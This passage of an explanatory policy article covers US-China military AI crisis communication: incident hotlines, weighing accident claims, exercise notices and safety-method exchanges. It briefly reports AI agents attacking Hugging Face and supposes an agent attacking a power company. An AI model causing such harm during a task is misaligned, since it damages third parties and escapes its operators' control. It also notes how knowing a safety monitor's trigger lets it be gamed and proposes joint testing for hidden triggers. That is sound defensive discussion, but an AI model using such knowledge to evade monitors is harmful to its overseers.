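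Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. A government cannot warn a rival about an accident it does not know about, and OpenAI itself took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

The country that receives a message also has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose an AI agent has attacked a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. Beijing believes that Washington would make this call after 95 per cent of real accidents, but also after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. The chance that it was an accident is then

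(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70.

The call helps, but leaves a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. If Washington also sends computer logs so hard to forge that it could produce them after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance that it was an accident rises to 95 per cent. Those logs might also reveal how the American agent works, so the two governments could agree in advance on a short list of records that support a claim of accident, such as when the agent started, what task it received and when someone shut it down.

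A channel is also useless if nobody answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three staff members of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for regular contact before an emergency. Routine test calls would cost almost nothing and would show each side how quickly the other replies.

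The Chinese and American militaries already hold regular talks on other subjects. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their annual maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The maritime talks review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and the two militaries could add uncrewed vessels and drones to the agenda. Officers who deal with dangerous encounters would then discuss these systems, whereas the Treasury secretary has spoken most about the AI dialogue on the American side.

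### Which steps each side could check

Four practical steps differ in how far a rival can check them and in what it might learn:

| Step | What a rival can check | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether calls get a prompt answer, and some of the evidence in a message | That a system failed, and perhaps how |
| Shared testing terms | Whether official documents use them, but not whether tests follow them | Almost nothing |
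| Notice of exercises | Whether ships, aircraft and drones appear where and when the notice says | Dates and places that it could often observe anyway |
| Exchanges on safety methods | Whether a published method works, but not whether the other side uses it | Little from general methods, a great deal from lists of attacks |

The easiest step for rival militaries is to agree on terms. If they agreed on what "major military action" means, Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks would be easier to check against later conduct. Officials could also define "human control" as an operator having enough time and information to stop an attack, which would exclude an off switch that nobody can reach in time.

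A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent for giving rivals notice of exercises. Each side agreed to notify the other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and radar and satellites could confirm the launches. With drones, a rival could confirm that 50 had flown, but not whether software or pilots had controlled them, so a notice should cover large exercises with uncrewed vehicles whatever their level of autonomy. Navies would still have to handle surprise drills separately, because some exercises lose their value if a rival knows about them in advance.

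Exchanges on safety methods need the most careful limits. Testers could safely discuss statistics, ways to keep training and test images apart, and training that helps operators catch a machine's mistakes. They should withhold the exact conditions in which a safety monitor takes over. For example, a pilot who knew that a drone turns away whenever another aircraft comes within 200 metres could drive it off by flying close.

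China and the United States could start by testing the same open civilian model, one that neither uses as a weapon. Both would check it for errors and hidden triggers using an agreed method, then compare results. Either side could repeat the other's tests without revealing a military system. This would not prove that either country's weapons are safe, but the engineers would get to know each other, which according to Ding makes later cooperation on more complex technology possible.

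Even harmless talks produce some intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that safety discussions give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States. Each government should therefore decide before a meeting what its experts may discuss, and expect to learn from the other side's questions as well as its answers. For example, if Chinese testers keep asking how to detect false satellite signals, Chinese drones may have trouble detecting them.
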